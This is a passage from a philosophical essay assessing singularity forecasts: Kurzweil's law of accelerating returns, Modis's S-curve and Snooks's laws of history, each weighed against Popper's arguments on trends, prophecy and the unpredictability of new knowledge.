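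Kurzweil tried to avoid picking the points himself by using fifteen lists from sources including the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the American Museum of Natural History. This addresses any bias peculiar to him, but the compilers could all share the tendency to include too many recent events. The lists are also not independent of one another, because two came from Theodore Modis, who had built his own from other people's.

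Kurzweil's account of these "paradigm shifts" also mixes different measurements. For *Homo sapiens* he counts the hundreds of thousands of years the species took to evolve, but for the printing press and the mobile phone he counts the time before most people used them. A fall from the first number to the second does not measure the acceleration of any one thing. The coal and computing figures already show that technology changed faster after 1800 than before. The chart was supposed to connect those centuries to the previous billions of years, and the choice of milestones makes that connection very weak.

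Kurzweil based his 2045 date for the singularity on his projections of computing power, not on the chart. He projected that machine intelligence would by then vastly exceed the combined intelligence of all humans. *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) keeps that date, along with his forecast, first published in 1999, that AI will match human abilities by 2029. However accurate his other dated predictions have been, the case for these two depends on recent trends in computing and AI, and would be the same without the six epochs.

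### Can one law cover genes and microchips?

Kurzweil applies one law to both biological evolution and technology, which requires specific versions of the pro-naturalistic assumption. He treats the two as a single process, assumes that "order" can be measured throughout it, and expects it to continue whatever people decide.

He argues that biology and technology form a single process because humans evolved and then made technology, and because both reuse earlier results. He acknowledges that variety comes from mutation in biology and from human ingenuity and markets in technology. But this difference affects speed, since mutations arise without regard to their usefulness, while engineers work toward a goal and copy ideas from unrelated fields. Two processes can therefore each build on their own past and still grow at different rates. Sergei Tsirel (2020), in *Big History and Singularity as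 Metaphors, Hypotheses and Prediction*, goes further, arguing that geological evolution does not belong in any such series because its relations with biological evolution are complex and have no definite direction. He grants that social history is easy to present as a continuation of biology, but doubts that it is one.

Kurzweil defines "order" as how well information fits a purpose. He distinguishes it from the quantity of information, since a smaller file may serve the purpose better, and from complexity, since a simple theory may improve on a complicated one. The purpose is survival for living things and making money for a program that trades shares. Survival and money have no common measure, so saying that order has doubled between living things and trading programs has no clear meaning. It is even harder to say what purpose the first atoms served.

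Sharov and Gordon (2013), in *Life Before Earth*, measured genome complexity by the amount of functional DNA that does not repeat, because some single-celled organisms have far more total DNA than humans do. They plotted this amount for major groups of organisms against the time when each group arose. The points lay near a line on which genome complexity doubles every 376 million years. Extended back to a single pair of DNA letters, the line puts the origin of life 9.7 billion years ago, give or take 2.5 billion, although the Earth is only 4.5 billion years old.

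Sharov and Gordon conclude that life began elsewhere and reached Earth later. Some biologists have suggested instead that evolution was faster at first because the first organisms had no competition, which most readers will find easier to believe. Sharov and Gordon reply that early evolution should have been slower, since cells had not yet developed accurate copying. Sharov and Gordon's result depends on how stable the rate was over billions of years from which no genomes survive. Their figures also give little support to a universal law. Bacteria took about twice as long as more complex cells to double their genomes, and archaea, another group of single-celled organisms, took almost three times as long. For modern humans they estimate a doubling time of about 20 years, but only by counting books, computers and the internet, which is a different measure from DNA.

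Human choice is a problem for the law because Kurzweil's own model includes it. People decide how much to spend on computing, and investors decide whether to fund the next paradigm. Randy Isaac, head of basic science at IBM when Kurzweil wrote, described Moore's law as a set of industry expectations and goals. If he was right, companies kept to the schedule partly because they had adopted it. Kurzweil prefers to explain the trend by an underlying evolutionary process, and he finds it remarkable that chaotic human rivalry produces such smooth curves.

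He has a point, because totals can be regular even when individual decisions are not. If one company gives up, a competitor may take its place. Fisher and Severini report that Vinge made a similar argument in 1993, saying that the advantages of superhuman machines would be so great that people would stop at nothing to get them first. This is a plausible reason to expect a trend to persist, but it depends on profits, military rivalry and the lack of an enforceable agreement to stop, all of which people can change by acting together.

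In *Googling the Future*, Horner objects that Kurzweil writes "will" where he is entitled only to "may". This objection fits the evidence well, since the best data cover one industry for one century. Horner also thinks that Kurzweil has mistaken temporary and local phenomena for a metaphysical principle, and that such forecasts devalue people's ability to shape technology. The last complaint concerns the effects of believing Kurzweil's law and does not show that the law is false. In *Appendix L*, the historian Michael Bess places Kurzweil's cosmic story in the tradition of Hegel and the Jesuit thinker Teilhard de Chardin, and considers it a matter of faith.

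### Modis's S-curve and Kurzweil's reply

In 2002 Modis, a physicist turned business forecaster, combined thirteen lists of turning points into 28 milestones and assumed that all were equally important. He defined importance as the complexity a milestone adds, multiplied by the time until the next one, so a milestone followed by half as long a gap must have added twice the complexity. From this he derived his single S-curve, with the present about halfway along it. If he is right, milestones should come further apart from now on. In *Fresh Look at the Global History*, a review of a collection of papers on the singularity, Harper (2020) reports that Modis called forecasting a singularity "pure speculation" in that collection.

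Kurzweil replies that Modis has mistaken the S-curve of a single paradigm for the curve of the whole process. In his view, when one method reaches its ceiling, another with a higher ceiling takes over. He doesn't deny that there is a final ceiling, set by how much computing matter and energy can support, but he expects it to matter only in a couple of centuries. So the two men disagree about how high the ceiling is. Kurzweil at least uses information from outside the curve, since physics allows computers far more powerful than today's. But that doesn't mean anyone will find a way to build them, or do so on schedule.

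Modis bases his estimate on the curve alone, and his method is more vulnerable than Kurzweil's chart to an excess of recent milestones. Because he calculates complexity from the gaps between milestones, a historian who lists too many modern events automatically creates an apparent surge in modern complexity. Modis also inferred that the universe is about halfway through its life, but 28 dates are weak evidence for that conclusion.

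Modis's forecast that internet use among Americans would level off at about 72 percent has already failed. Smartphones and cheaper connections probably brought many of the additional users online. If so, a new paradigm raised the ceiling, much as Kurzweil would have predicted. This one failure doesn't show that Modis is wrong about the history of the universe.

Specialists who work with these long series disagree about what they show. In the collection that Harper reviews, Andrey Korotayev defends hyperbolic growth, while another contributor finds a series of S-curves inside one larger S-curve. A third, Sergey Dobrolyubov, accepts the hyperbolic pattern but questions its rate near the end, and in his model the singularity falls in 3930. *Tickling the Dragon's Tail of Complexity*, a later article in the same field, describes a hyperbolic trend toward a singularity within decades but adds that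 the trend is unlikely to continue.

### Snooks's alternative

Snooks extends his charge of historicism from Kurzweil to the whole approach. In the title of his chapter in the same collection, he asks whether the singularity is a scientific concept or "the Metaphysical Construct of Historicism". According to Harper, Snooks argues that singularity theorists apply simple models to unsuitable evidence, and that careful empirical work shows an exponential megatrend rather than a hyperbolic one, so the mathematical singularity disappears.

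Snooks (2002), in *Uncovering the Laws of Global History*, holds that history has laws. He says that they are easy to derive but that the process producing them is hard to model. An earlier version from 2000 contrasts an "old historicist fallacy" with his own "existential" method. His model starts from people's desire to survive and prosper and the strategies they use to do so, which are larger families, conquest, trade and new technology. In this model, a society grows while its strategy works and enters a crisis when the strategy is exhausted. Snooks derives his laws from the model, whereas Kurzweil infers one from a chart.

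This is an improvement in one respect, because a model of why people invest in technology can explain why growth might stop, as Kremer's model did for population, while a bare curve cannot. But Snooks also wants to predict. In another article, *Big History or Big Theory?*, he presents the search for laws of life as a basis for "sensible and useful predictions about the future", and asks whether one theory could also cover inorganic structures. The charge of historicism therefore applies to him too.

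Snooks's own account of life on Earth also comes close to the hyperbolic pattern he rejects. *As Big as it Gets*, a review of his theory of life, describes a series of great transformations whose durations shrink geometrically while the total mass of living things rises roughly in proportion. If each stage lasted a third as long as the one before, the infinite series would end after one and a half times the length of its first stage. Snooks can avoid such an end date only if his model gives a reason for the series to stop or slow down first.

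He maintains that global history could not exist without underlying laws. Popper accepted that every event has causes that follow laws, but he denied that the sequence of events as a whole must follow a law.

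## Popper on laws, trends and prophecy

Karl Popper (1902–1994), one of the best-known philosophers of science of the twentieth century, was briefly a Marxist as a teenager. He came to think that Marxists and many other social theorists had tried to copy the predictions of physics without understanding how physicists make them. He set out this criticism in *The Poverty of Historicism*, published as three journal articles in 1944 and 1945 and as a book in 1957. He presented a shorter version, "Prediction and Prophecy in the Social Sciences", at a philosophy congress in Amsterdam in 1948.

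Popper sorted historicist doctrines into two groups, according to whether the methods of physics are supposed to work for society. Supporters of anti-naturalistic doctrines deny that they do. They argue, for example, that nobody can repeat a social experiment under the same conditions, and that each historical period has its own regularities. Supporters of pro-naturalistic doctrines think the methods do work, and their usual model is astronomy. They argue that if astronomers can predict eclipses from the laws of motion, social scientists should be able to predict revolutions from the laws of history. One writer can hold doctrines of both kinds.

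Singularity forecasts based on history are mostly pro-naturalistic. Forecasters measure a quantity, fit an equation to it and extend the equation. Henry Adams borrowed his equations from comets and electricity. Popper's objection was that writers who reason this way misunderstand physics, not that society is too mysterious for science.

### Laws and trends

For Popper, a law is a universal statement. The conservation of energy, for example, implies that no perpetual motion machine exists anywhere, at any time, so a single working machine would refute it. A trend is a singular historical fact, meaning that some quantity moved in some direction in a particular place and period. The statement "World population rose between 1900 and 2000" describes a trend. It will remain true whether the population in 2100 is 20 billion or zero, so by itself it implies nothing about 2100.

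Popper used population growth as his example of a trend. He warned that a trend that had lasted for hundreds or even thousands of years might change within a decade. Three years after his book came out, von Foerster and his colleagues published their doomsday equation, and within ten years of that the population growth rate had peaked.

Popper gave two reasons for doubting that history has laws as well as trends. The first was that human history is a single process, and scientists can't test a universal hypothesis if they only ever observe one case. Someone who had carefully watched only one caterpillar could not predict that it would become a butterfly. The second was that no chain of three or more causally connected events follows a single law. When the wind shakes a branch and an apple falls and bruises, physics and chemistry explain each step, but no single law covers the whole sequence.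 The same argument applies to a historical sequence such as farming, industry and then thinking machines, which is a much longer chain of events.

The philosopher Bengoetxea (2025), in *Miseria del transhumanismo* ("The Poverty of Transhumanism"), reports that Popper did not consider these two arguments conclusive. Popper relied on a third, that trends depend on conditions. A trend results from laws acting in particular circumstances, and when the circumstances change, the trend may slow, stop or reverse. Popper argued that historicists treat their trends as unconditional.

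### Conditional predictions and eclipses

Popper used a breaking thread to illustrate how scientists explain an event, in a passage that the website Farnam Street quotes. The laws are that every kind of thread has a maximum weight it can hold, and that for this kind the maximum is one pound. The initial conditions are that this is a thread of that kind and that someone hung two pounds on it. Together these imply that the thread breaks. The laws alone don't imply that anyone will hang too much weight on such a thread, so they imply only a conditional prediction, that it will break if someone hangs more than a pound on it.

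The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* describes how Popper generalized this. Scientific predictions normally have the form "If X takes place, then Y will take place". He called an unconditional statement, "Y will take place", a prophecy. Scientists make prophecies only by combining conditional predictions with evidence that the conditions hold. To forecast the date of an eclipse, an astronomer combines the law of gravity with the measured positions and speeds of the Sun, Earth and Moon, and assumes that nothing else will disturb them.

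That last assumption is safe for eclipses because of unusual features of the solar system. Popper argued that long-term prophecies are possible only for systems that are "well isolated, stationary, and recurrent". The solar system is isolated because empty space separates it from other stars. It is stationary because the masses and forces hardly change, so today's measurements stay useful for centuries. It is recurrent because the same motions repeat, which lets astronomers check their methods against many past eclipses. Popper said such systems are very rare in nature and that modern society is surely not one of them, so the successful prediction of eclipses is no reason to expect that we can predict revolutions.

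Requiring every forecast to have all three of his features would be too strict. Physicists can confidently predict that half of a sample of plutonium-239 will decay in about 24,000 years, although the sample never returns to its earlier state. They can do this because they have tested the decay law on many other samples and almost nothing on Earth changes the rate. Recurrence and isolation are useful evidence that a law is right and that its conditions will last, but a forecaster may have other evidence for both claims.

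The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also attributes to Popper the claim that prophecy about history is impossible in principle because every historical event is unique. That argument would also rule out predicting eclipses, since every eclipse is unique in its date and path. To fall under the same law, events only need to be alike in the respects that the law covers. Popper did think there were conditional laws about society, and one of his examples was that a government cannot put tariffs on farm imports and reduce the cost of living at the same time.

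The eclipse argument also does not require human action to be free of causes. The Marxist writer George Novack notes in *George Novack's Understanding History* that Popper accepted a kind of necessity in physics but did not extend determinism to society. Even if Popper was wrong about that and every decision has a fixed cause, a forecaster would still need to know society's starting conditions and everything that might disturb them, and nobody knows either.

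Anyone who forecasts a singularity predicts that the conditions of human life will change beyond recognition. Some of those conditions, such as markets, companies and governments, keep technology growing, so the forecaster must also explain why the growth would continue while they change.

### When a trend can be projected

Popper allowed some use of trends in prediction. "Explained trends do exist", he wrote, but they persist only while certain specific initial conditions persist. Bengoetxea confirms that if someone could derive a trend from laws, Popper would let them use it to make predictions, much like a law. This position is more permissive than the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests when it says that neither conditional nor unconditional predictions can rest on trends.

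Demographers do something close to this. Everyone who will be 60 in 2060 was born around 2000 and is already in the records. Death rates by age change slowly, so a demographer can estimate the number of 60-year-olds in 2060 fairly well, and can name the events that would make the estimate wrong, such as a nuclear war or a drug that greatly extended life. The number of babies born in 2060 is much harder to forecast because it depends on the choices of people who are now children or not yet born.

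Popper added that the conditions behind a trend may themselves be trends, which makes his test harder to pass. If computing improves because spending on it rises, and spending rises because profits do, the forecaster has explained one trend by a second and the second by a third. The explanation has to end in something the forecaster has independent reason to expect will last until the forecast date. To pass the test, a forecaster must therefore say what produces the trend, list the conditions this depends on, and give a reason to think they will hold for long enough.

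### Testing Kurzweil's law and the doomsday equation

The table applies this test to the steps in Kurzweil's argument from the law of accelerating returns.

| Step | Kind of statement | What else must be true |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed sum bought more and more computing during the twentieth century, with shrinking doubling times | Trend | Nothing, since it describes the past |
| When one kind of hardware reaches its limit, a better kind replaces it | Generalization from four replacements | A better kind is physically possible, engineers find it in time, and investors pay for it |
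| Better computers speed up the design of their successors | Conditional claim | Design problems do not get harder faster than the tools improve |
| Spending on computing grows exponentially | Trend | Buyers keep finding uses worth the cost, and no war, ban or energy shortage stops them |
| $1,000 will buy the capacity of all human brains around 2049 | Prophecy | Every condition above holds for half a century |
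| A singularity will happen around 2045 | Prophecy | Someone also writes software that turns this capacity into intelligence |

Kurzweil discussed some of these conditions, including physical limits and spending, but he called the trend a law, which implies that the remaining conditions will continue to hold. His strongest evidence is that the trend in computing continued through two world wars and the Great Depression, so it does not depend on peace or prosperity. But this evidence covers only conditions that have occurred, which do not include a worldwide ban on advanced chips or a decade in which no successor to the current technology appears.

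Kurzweil's claim is more defensible as a conditional prediction. If spending keeps rising at its past rate, a successor to each technology arrives on time, and design problems don't become too hard for the available tools, computing power per dollar will reach the level he forecast. Popper would not object to the form of that statement. Most of the remaining disagreement would be about how likely the conditions are, which depends on engineering, economics and politics.

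The doomsday equation's fit to past populations describes a trend, and its date in 2026 is a prophecy. Von Foerster and his colleagues linked the trend to the prophecy with their idea that larger populations cooperate better.

The 1960 population forecast left out two conditions, that death rates could keep falling and that parents would have as many children when more of their children survived. There was already good reason to doubt the second. Demographers had described how birth rates in Europe fell some decades after death rates did, and the same could happen elsewhere. Applying Popper's test at the time would have shown that the curve depended on a condition that had already failed in the richest countries, although it would not have given the correct population for 2020.

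### Popper's critique applied to transhumanism

Transhumanism is a movement that advocates using technology to overcome human biological limits. Bengoetxea argues in *Argumentos de Razón Técnica* that its predictions repeat the error Popper found in Marx, which was to mistake historical trends for inexorable laws. Marx predicted that workers' wages and capitalists' profits would fall and that the most advanced capitalist countries would have socialist revolutions. Popper thought these predictions were testable and wrong, but he did not think their failure made Marx's theory unscientific. In his view, later Marxists made it unscientific by adjusting it to fit whatever happened.

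Bengoetxea makes the same complaint about Moore's law and Kurzweil's law, saying that neither is a law of nature and that at most they describe temporary tendencies. A singularity forecast based on them is therefore a prophecy. The comparison with Marx also fits because Kurzweil has made testable claims, with dates in 2029 and 2045. If he revises those dates each time one passes, he will be doing what the later Marxists did.

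Bengoetxea quotes the philosopher Max More, who wrote in 2013 that transhumanism predicts nothing specific and depends on very general expectations of continued technological progress. Bengoetxea replies that transhumanism then has little to offer as a theory, since almost any movement could say it hopes to shape a better future. This seems too harsh. An expectation that medicine and computing will keep improving for some decades is vague, but it can still be reasonable, and people plan their pensions and careers around expectations like it.

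Bengoetxea adds four arguments that do not come from Popper, and they are weaker than the ones that do:

- Computers cannot solve some well-defined problems at all, and others would take them a hopelessly long time. This is true, but human researchers face the same limits, and nobody has shown that building better machines requires solving such problems. His further point is stronger. New hardware also needs mines, materials and large amounts of capital, and these may not speed up when the software does.
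- In chaotic systems, tiny differences at the start lead to large differences later. This makes detailed forecasts unreliable, but averages can still be predictable. Meteorologists cannot forecast the weather on a given day next July, yet they know that July in Madrid will be warmer than January.
- Computer models of nature simplify it. So do all models, and the important question is whether the simplification changes the answer.
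- No process on Earth can grow exponentially forever. Kurzweil agrees that there is a ceiling, and his forecast only requires growth to continue until 2045.

Bengoetxea also claims that the evidence makes it much more probable that many sciences will run into limits during this century. This is also a long-range forecast, and it needs the same support as a prediction that progress will accelerate, but he does not list the conditions it depends on. He reports Popper's allowance for explained trends but does not ask whether anyone could explain the trends in computing well enough to qualify. He also sets aside whether Popper was right, so his argument depends on Popper's being sound.

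### Did anyone hold the view that Popper attacked?

*Notes on the Problem of Historical Laws*, by the German-American philosopher Marcuse (1959), reviewed Popper's book for *Partisan Review*. Popper had dedicated the book to the victims of the fascist and communist belief in "Inexorable Laws of Historical Destiny", and he admitted constructing arguments for historicism that, as far as he knew, no historicist had ever put forward. Marcuse asked why a critic should have to construct the position he attacks, and often could not tell whose theory Popper was refuting. Philosophers had normally used "historicism" for the view that each culture is unique and must be understood on its own terms, and prediction and laws of history were not central to that view. Marcuse thought Popper's version combined pieces of incompatible theories.

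Marcuse also defended a modest kind of prediction. He argued that new knowledge changes history only when society accepts it, and that acceptance depends on the society's needs and capabilities, which are observable as tendencies. He thought these tendencies give a basis for prediction, but that such prediction "is never more than projection of tendencies".

Marcuse's complaint that Popper invented his target may be right as intellectual history, but it doesn't help Kurzweil, who claims a general law of evolution and derives dated forecasts from it. Other writers make no such claim. Chalmers, for instance, argues from conditions to a conclusion and allows for defeaters, so Popper's critique of historicism largely doesn't apply to his argument. Marcuse is therefore right that critics should check what each author claims before calling it historicist. Popper could also accept projecting tendencies,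 provided someone states what the tendencies depend on.

### Can a single history test a law?

In a 1978 article, the philosopher Peter Urbach asked whether any of Popper's arguments against historicism is valid. Bengoetxea uses Urbach's reconstruction of these arguments, which makes their weak points easier to see. In the argument about single processes, Popper treats a law of history as having the form "every x has property P", where the only x is the whole of history so far. The law cannot be tested, because there is no other case to test it on.

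But we can test a claim based on the earlier parts of a long process against the later parts. The doomsday equation described a single process, the growth of the human population, and the figures for 2000 and 2020 refuted it. Cosmologists have only one universe to observe, yet they test theories about its expansion. So Popper was wrong if he meant that no one can test a hypothesis about a unique process.

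A weaker version of his point still holds. Because there is only one history, nobody can change a condition and rerun events to see whether the pattern survives. An equation that fits two thousand years of data may therefore depend on a condition that happened to hold throughout. This is why Kremer's comparison of isolated regions, though small, provided evidence that the curve for the whole world could not.

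Popper's argument about trends has a different problem. He divides forecasts into conditional predictions, which are scientific, and unconditional prophecies, which are not. He concludes that historicism is unscientific because historicists can only make prophecies. But some unconditional prophecies are good science, such as the forecast of an eclipse. If Popper meant only prophecies that nobody has derived from laws and known conditions, he was right that they are unscientific, but he must then show that historicists can never derive theirs in this way. He showed only that the historicists he discussed had not, so the argument does not apply to a forecaster who does.

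### Popper without his rejection of induction

Popper's most controversial view was that science makes no use of induction, which is reasoning from observed cases to unobserved ones. He held that scientists guess at theories and try to refute them, and that passing a test never makes a theory even probable. The philosopher of science Norton argues in *The Rise and Fall of Karl Popper's Anti-inductivism* that science does not work this way. Biologists defending evolution and climate scientists defending their findings assemble evidence and judge how strongly it supports each conclusion. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has a fixed scale for these judgments, on which "very likely" means a probability of 90 to 100 percent.

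Norton's criticism affects the distinction between laws and trends, though he does not discuss it specifically. He cites the philosopher Wesley Salmon's argument that Popper cannot explain why it is rational to act on a prediction. On Popper's account, a well-tested theory is one that nobody has refuted yet, which gives no reason to expect its next prediction to come true. If so, Popper also has no reason to trust an eclipse forecast more than a prophecy of revolution. The law of gravity is a better guide to next year than a population curve only if past success counts as evidence about the future.

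If past success does count as evidence, though, laws are again easy to distinguish from trends. Physicists have tested the law of gravity on falling stones, tides, moons and spacecraft, under widely varying conditions. A historical trend has usually continued under only one or a few sets of conditions. The law's record is therefore much better evidence than the trend's about what will happen when conditions change.

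This also fits Norton's own theory that no universal rule makes inductive inferences good or bad, and that each one depends on facts about its subject. Darwin could reason from pigeon breeding to natural selection because animals inherit traits from their parents, whether a breeder or a shortage of food decides which ones reproduce. Likewise, projecting a trend is reasonable when some fact about the subject supports it. People do this when they expect a child to outgrow a pair of shoes or a shop to be busy in December. They know roughly what causes the pattern, and they would change their expectation if the cause changed.

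Norton's climate example even has the conditional form Popper recommended. The central prediction, as Norton describes it, is that continued human action will lead to further warming. How much people will emit is a separate question.

So an inductivist can reject Popper's theory of science and still ask a singularity forecaster for much the same thing Popper did. The inductivist does not require a law, since well-supported facts about an industry may be enough. But those facts also limit how far ahead the forecast can reach. If chipmakers already have the next generation of chips working in the laboratory and are building the factories, that is a good reason to project the trend for another five years, but it gives almost no evidence about the chips of 2070.

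## Popper's argument that new knowledge cannot be predicted

Popper did not think that his criticism of historical laws had refuted historicism. It showed only that historicism was a poor method that produced no results. In a preface written for the 1957 book, which also opens the Spanish edition, *La miseria del historicismo* (1972), he announced that he had since found a real refutation. He claimed to have shown "for strictly logical reasons" that nobody can predict the future course of history, and he summarized the argument in five steps:

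1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can use rational or scientific methods to predict how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore, nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. There can therefore be no "theoretical history", meaning a science of historical development that supports predictions in the way theoretical physics does.
5. Historicists are therefore pursuing a mistaken aim, and historicism collapses.

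Few people would dispute step 1. Popper pointed out that even those who consider ideas a by-product of material conditions have to accept it. He called step 2 the decisive step. He thought it obvious that if knowledge grows, we can't anticipate today what we will know only tomorrow, but he admitted that this was not a logical proof. For a proof he referred readers to other works, in which he argued that no predictor can foresee its own future results.

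### Predicting a discovery by making it

The simpler defence is that anyone who could state today what scientists will discover in 2050, and had good grounds for believing it, would already have made the discovery.

The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre gave the best-known illustration in *After Virtue* (1981). In the Stone Age, one person predicts to another that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. The other asks what a wheel is. To answer, the forecaster has to describe a rim, spokes and a hub, and by doing so invents the wheel. MacIntyre applied the argument only to radically new concepts. He counted their invention as one of four sources of unpredictability in human affairs, along with choices people have not yet made, situations in which people try to outguess each other, and pure chance.

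Rescher (2012), in *The problem of future knowledge*, similarly argues that much of what people will know in the future is inscrutable to us now, with facts about the past as the main exception. Sometimes we cannot even ask the relevant question. Newton, for example, could not have wondered how to interpret quantum mechanics because he lacked the necessary concepts.

MacIntyre's example works because nobody in it has the concept of a wheel, but people have the concept of many inventions before anyone can build them. At the start of the twentieth century, some people predicted television without knowing how to build it. In 1871 the chemist Dmitri Mendeleev used gaps in his periodic table to predict the properties of several unknown elements, and in 1875 another chemist found one of them, gallium. Popper could reply that Mendeleev's table was the real discovery and that finding gallium only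 confirmed it. But then step 2 no longer rules out predicting what chemists will find in the laboratory, and such findings are the kind of event that changes history.

Good described superhuman machines in 1965, so a forecaster can say what they would be without having to invent one. In this respect they resemble television more than the wheel. MacIntyre's argument does apply to whatever those machines would discover, and to any idea that engineers still need to build them but nobody has had yet. A forecaster who names a date must assume either that no such idea is missing or that someone will have it in time, even though the forecaster cannot say what it is.

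David Gordon raises a more basic objection in *Popper and the Course of History* (Mises Wire). We can predict part of what people will know in the future, because they will still know much of what we know now. Popper would answer that he meant only knowledge we don't yet have. Gordon replies that this makes step 2 true by definition, and a definition cannot show that any such knowledge will ever exist. He compares Popper to a professor who tells a class that they will get some exam questions wrong, because nobody can know the answers to questions they don't know the answers to. The reason is true, but it doesn't show that the exam contains any such questions.

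Gordon is right about the logic. He also says he would bet that unforeseen knowledge will influence history, because it has done so many times before. That is an inductive argument, and Popper, who rejected induction, could not easily use it. But Gordon's objection does not help anyone forecasting a singularity, because they expect new knowledge to arrive faster than ever and so already accept the assumption that does not follow from Popper's definition.

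### The proof from self-prediction

Popper published his formal proof in a 1950 paper, "Indeterminism in Quantum Physics and in Classical Physics". By 1957 he was dissatisfied with it, and he wrote a new version that eventually appeared in *The Open Universe* (1982). He wanted to show that no scientific predictor, "human or machine", can use scientific methods to predict its own future results. In simplified form, the reasoning goes like this:

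1. A predictor gets its results by calculating from theories and data, and every calculation takes time.
2. At noon, a predictor starts to work out all the results it will have reached by one o'clock.
3. Those results depend on its own state and on everything it does during the hour, so it has to calculate its own behavior.
4. Its behavior during the hour includes working on this prediction. It must therefore predict its work on the prediction, and also the extra work that this requires, and so on.
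5. The extra work takes time too, so the predictor cannot finish ahead of itself. It has the full answer at one o'clock at the earliest, when it has already reached the results and there is nothing left to predict.
6. A second predictor could do the calculation instead. If it is identical to the first, it needs just as long. If it is faster, it can finish early, but it then has results of its own, which neither machine has predicted.
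7. The two machines together therefore cannot predict all their joint results, and adding more machines only creates a larger group with the same problem.

Step 7 matters most for history because scientists work as a community. Popper said explicitly that the proof covers "societies" of predictors that predict one another, so no society can scientifically predict its own future state of knowledge.

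The weak point is the regress in step 4, which wrongly suggests that a machine can't contain a complete description of itself. Von Neumann designed a self-reproducing machine that carries a full description of its own construction, and programmers have written many short programs that print their own text. The argument about time in step 5 is better, since a machine that imitates itself step by step can't reach a result sooner than it would have anyway. But some calculations have shortcuts. For example, anyone adding a long column of even numbers knows in advance that the total will be even. The seven steps therefore make it very plausible that a predictor can't foresee everything it will work out, but they don't identify a particular result that it must fail to foresee.

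In his 1950 paper, Popper had tried to use Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem to identify something a computer cannot predict about itself. Gödel proved that a consistent formal system that includes enough arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. Popper argued that a computer therefore cannot predict whether it will later be able to answer a question about the consistency of the information it has by then. However, an engineer could build a computer that responds to every such question with an error message, and the computer could easily predict that message.

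Popper wrote that he would not be surprised if someone found a simpler proof. Philosophers and scientists, including Michael Scriven and Donald MacKay, discussed simpler arguments in the 1960s. One of them requires only a machine that does the opposite of any prediction it is given. At one o'clock, a predictor must announce whether the machine will print 0 or 1 at two o'clock. The machine reads the announcement and prints the other number. Even with unlimited data and computing power, the predictor cannot make a correct announcement, though it may know that whatever it announces will be wrong.

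This argument is valid, and it describes an event that the predictor can't correctly announce in advance. But the event is trivial, and an engineer had to design the machine to do the opposite of what was predicted. The argument doesn't show whether chemists can foresee next year's chemistry. Popper conceded that his proof was rather formal and that people might suspect it had no real importance, even if they accepted its logic. The definitional argument does concern real discoveries, but it can't show that there will be any.

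### Can an outside predictor escape?

The contrary machine defeats a predictor only if it can read or work out the prediction. If the universe is deterministic, an observer outside it who knew its complete state and laws could calculate that the predictor will announce 0 and that the machine will then print 1. The proof is compatible with determinism because everything in the example could follow from earlier causes.

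The contrary machine would defeat its predictor even in a fully deterministic world, so step 2 of the proof does not depend on indeterminism. McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, wrongly explains that step by Popper's belief that the world is less like a clock, which runs predictably, than like a cloud, which keeps changing shape. Izolda Takács argues that the paradox rules out an omniscient predictor "even in a Platonic sense", so that scientific determinism contradicts itself. She is right if scientific determinism means that someone inside the universe could predict everything, which is roughly how Popper used the term, but she has not shown that events lack sufficient causes.

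Ordinary people can also predict a system from outside it. Astronomers can predict Jupiter's position because their calculations have no noticeable effect on the planet. A teacher can predict that a class will prove Pythagoras's theorem by Friday because the teacher already knows the theorem, even though it is new to the pupils. Humanity has no comparable outsider who already knows what it will discover. An advanced civilization or a superhuman machine that had worked out the physics people would otherwise discover in 2100 could predict our discoveries. But that knowledge would then already exist, and the predictor would still be unable to foresee all of its own later results.

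A forecast can also change the event it predicts once people hear it. McDonough points out that Marx published his analysis of capitalism's weaknesses, so capitalists could read it and change their practices to avoid a revolution. Popper called this influence the "Oedipus effect", after the Greek king whose parents abandoned him because of a prophecy and so helped it come true. As in that story, the effect can help a forecast come true, and it may have done so when chipmakers adopted Moore's law as a goal. Anyone forecasting a singularity therefore also has to predict how people will react to the forecast, such as by racing to build the machines or by banning them. This makes forecasting harder, but it doesn't always make the forecast self-defeating.

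### From unpredictable knowledge to unpredictable history

Even if step 2 is true, step 3 as Popper worded it doesn't follow. Something unpredictable can strongly influence the course of events and still leave many outcomes predictable. Popper drew a narrower conclusion just after listing the steps. He wrote that economists can still test theories by predicting what will happen under stated conditions, and that he had ruled out only the prediction of historical developments that the growth of knowledge might influence.

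Gordon also objects here that even if we can't know all the important developments of the next century, we might still know some of them, and the end of capitalism could be one. He says that Popper's supporters have an obvious answer but doesn't state it. Presumably it is that some unforeseen discovery could always save capitalism. That is true, but it shows only that the end of capitalism is not logically certain. By the same reasoning, nobody could predict next year's eclipses, because an unforeseen discovery might allow someone to move the Moon.

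A long-run prediction is harder to justify the more its outcome depends on discoveries that people might plausibly make. Such discoveries will hardly affect the number of 60-year-olds in 2060, but they can greatly change the food supply over a century. McDonough gives the example of Malthus, who, by McDonough's account, predicted that mass starvation would soon become inevitable. Malthus couldn't have foreseen that Fritz Haber would make ammonia from the nitrogen in air in 1909, which led to cheap fertilizer. The world now feeds about eight times as many people as it did in Malthus's day.

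On this test, a singularity is among the hardest events to predict because it would consist largely of new knowledge. Other unforeseen knowledge could also affect it, as it affected Malthus's forecast. The missing discoveries might be easy, very hard or impossible, and when a singularity happens, if it happens at all, depends on which.

Popper's argument mainly threatens forecasts that claim certainty. O'Hear (2024), in *The Grounds for Anti-Historicism*, describes Popper's opponents as people who thought they had, or could get, knowledge of society's future, and who believed this knowledge justified large-scale political action to remove obstacles to progress. Popper wanted to take away the intellectual support for such revolutions, and he could do that by showing that nobody has this knowledge. A revolutionary who gives socialism a 60 percent chance has a much weaker excuse for sacrificing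 people to it. But a forecaster who gives a singularity a 60 percent chance by 2060 isn't claiming to have deduced it. The forecaster still has to justify that number, but neither the contrary machine nor the regress shows that it is wrong.

The argument also affects how much social scientists can achieve. In *Scientific innovation and the limits of social scientific prediction*, Rosenberg (1993) agrees with the logical positivists, early twentieth-century philosophers who wanted to base all knowledge on observation and logic, that prediction is important to the growth of scientific knowledge. On this view, if unforeseeable innovations keep upsetting predictions about society, the social sciences can't accumulate knowledge the way physics does, however well they explain the past.

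Urbach returned to Popper's case in a 1985 essay, "Good and Bad Arguments against Historicism". As the title suggests, historicism can still be false even if one argument against it fails. Someone could reject all five steps of Popper's argument and still think Kurzweil mistook a trend for a law.

### The forecast inside the argument

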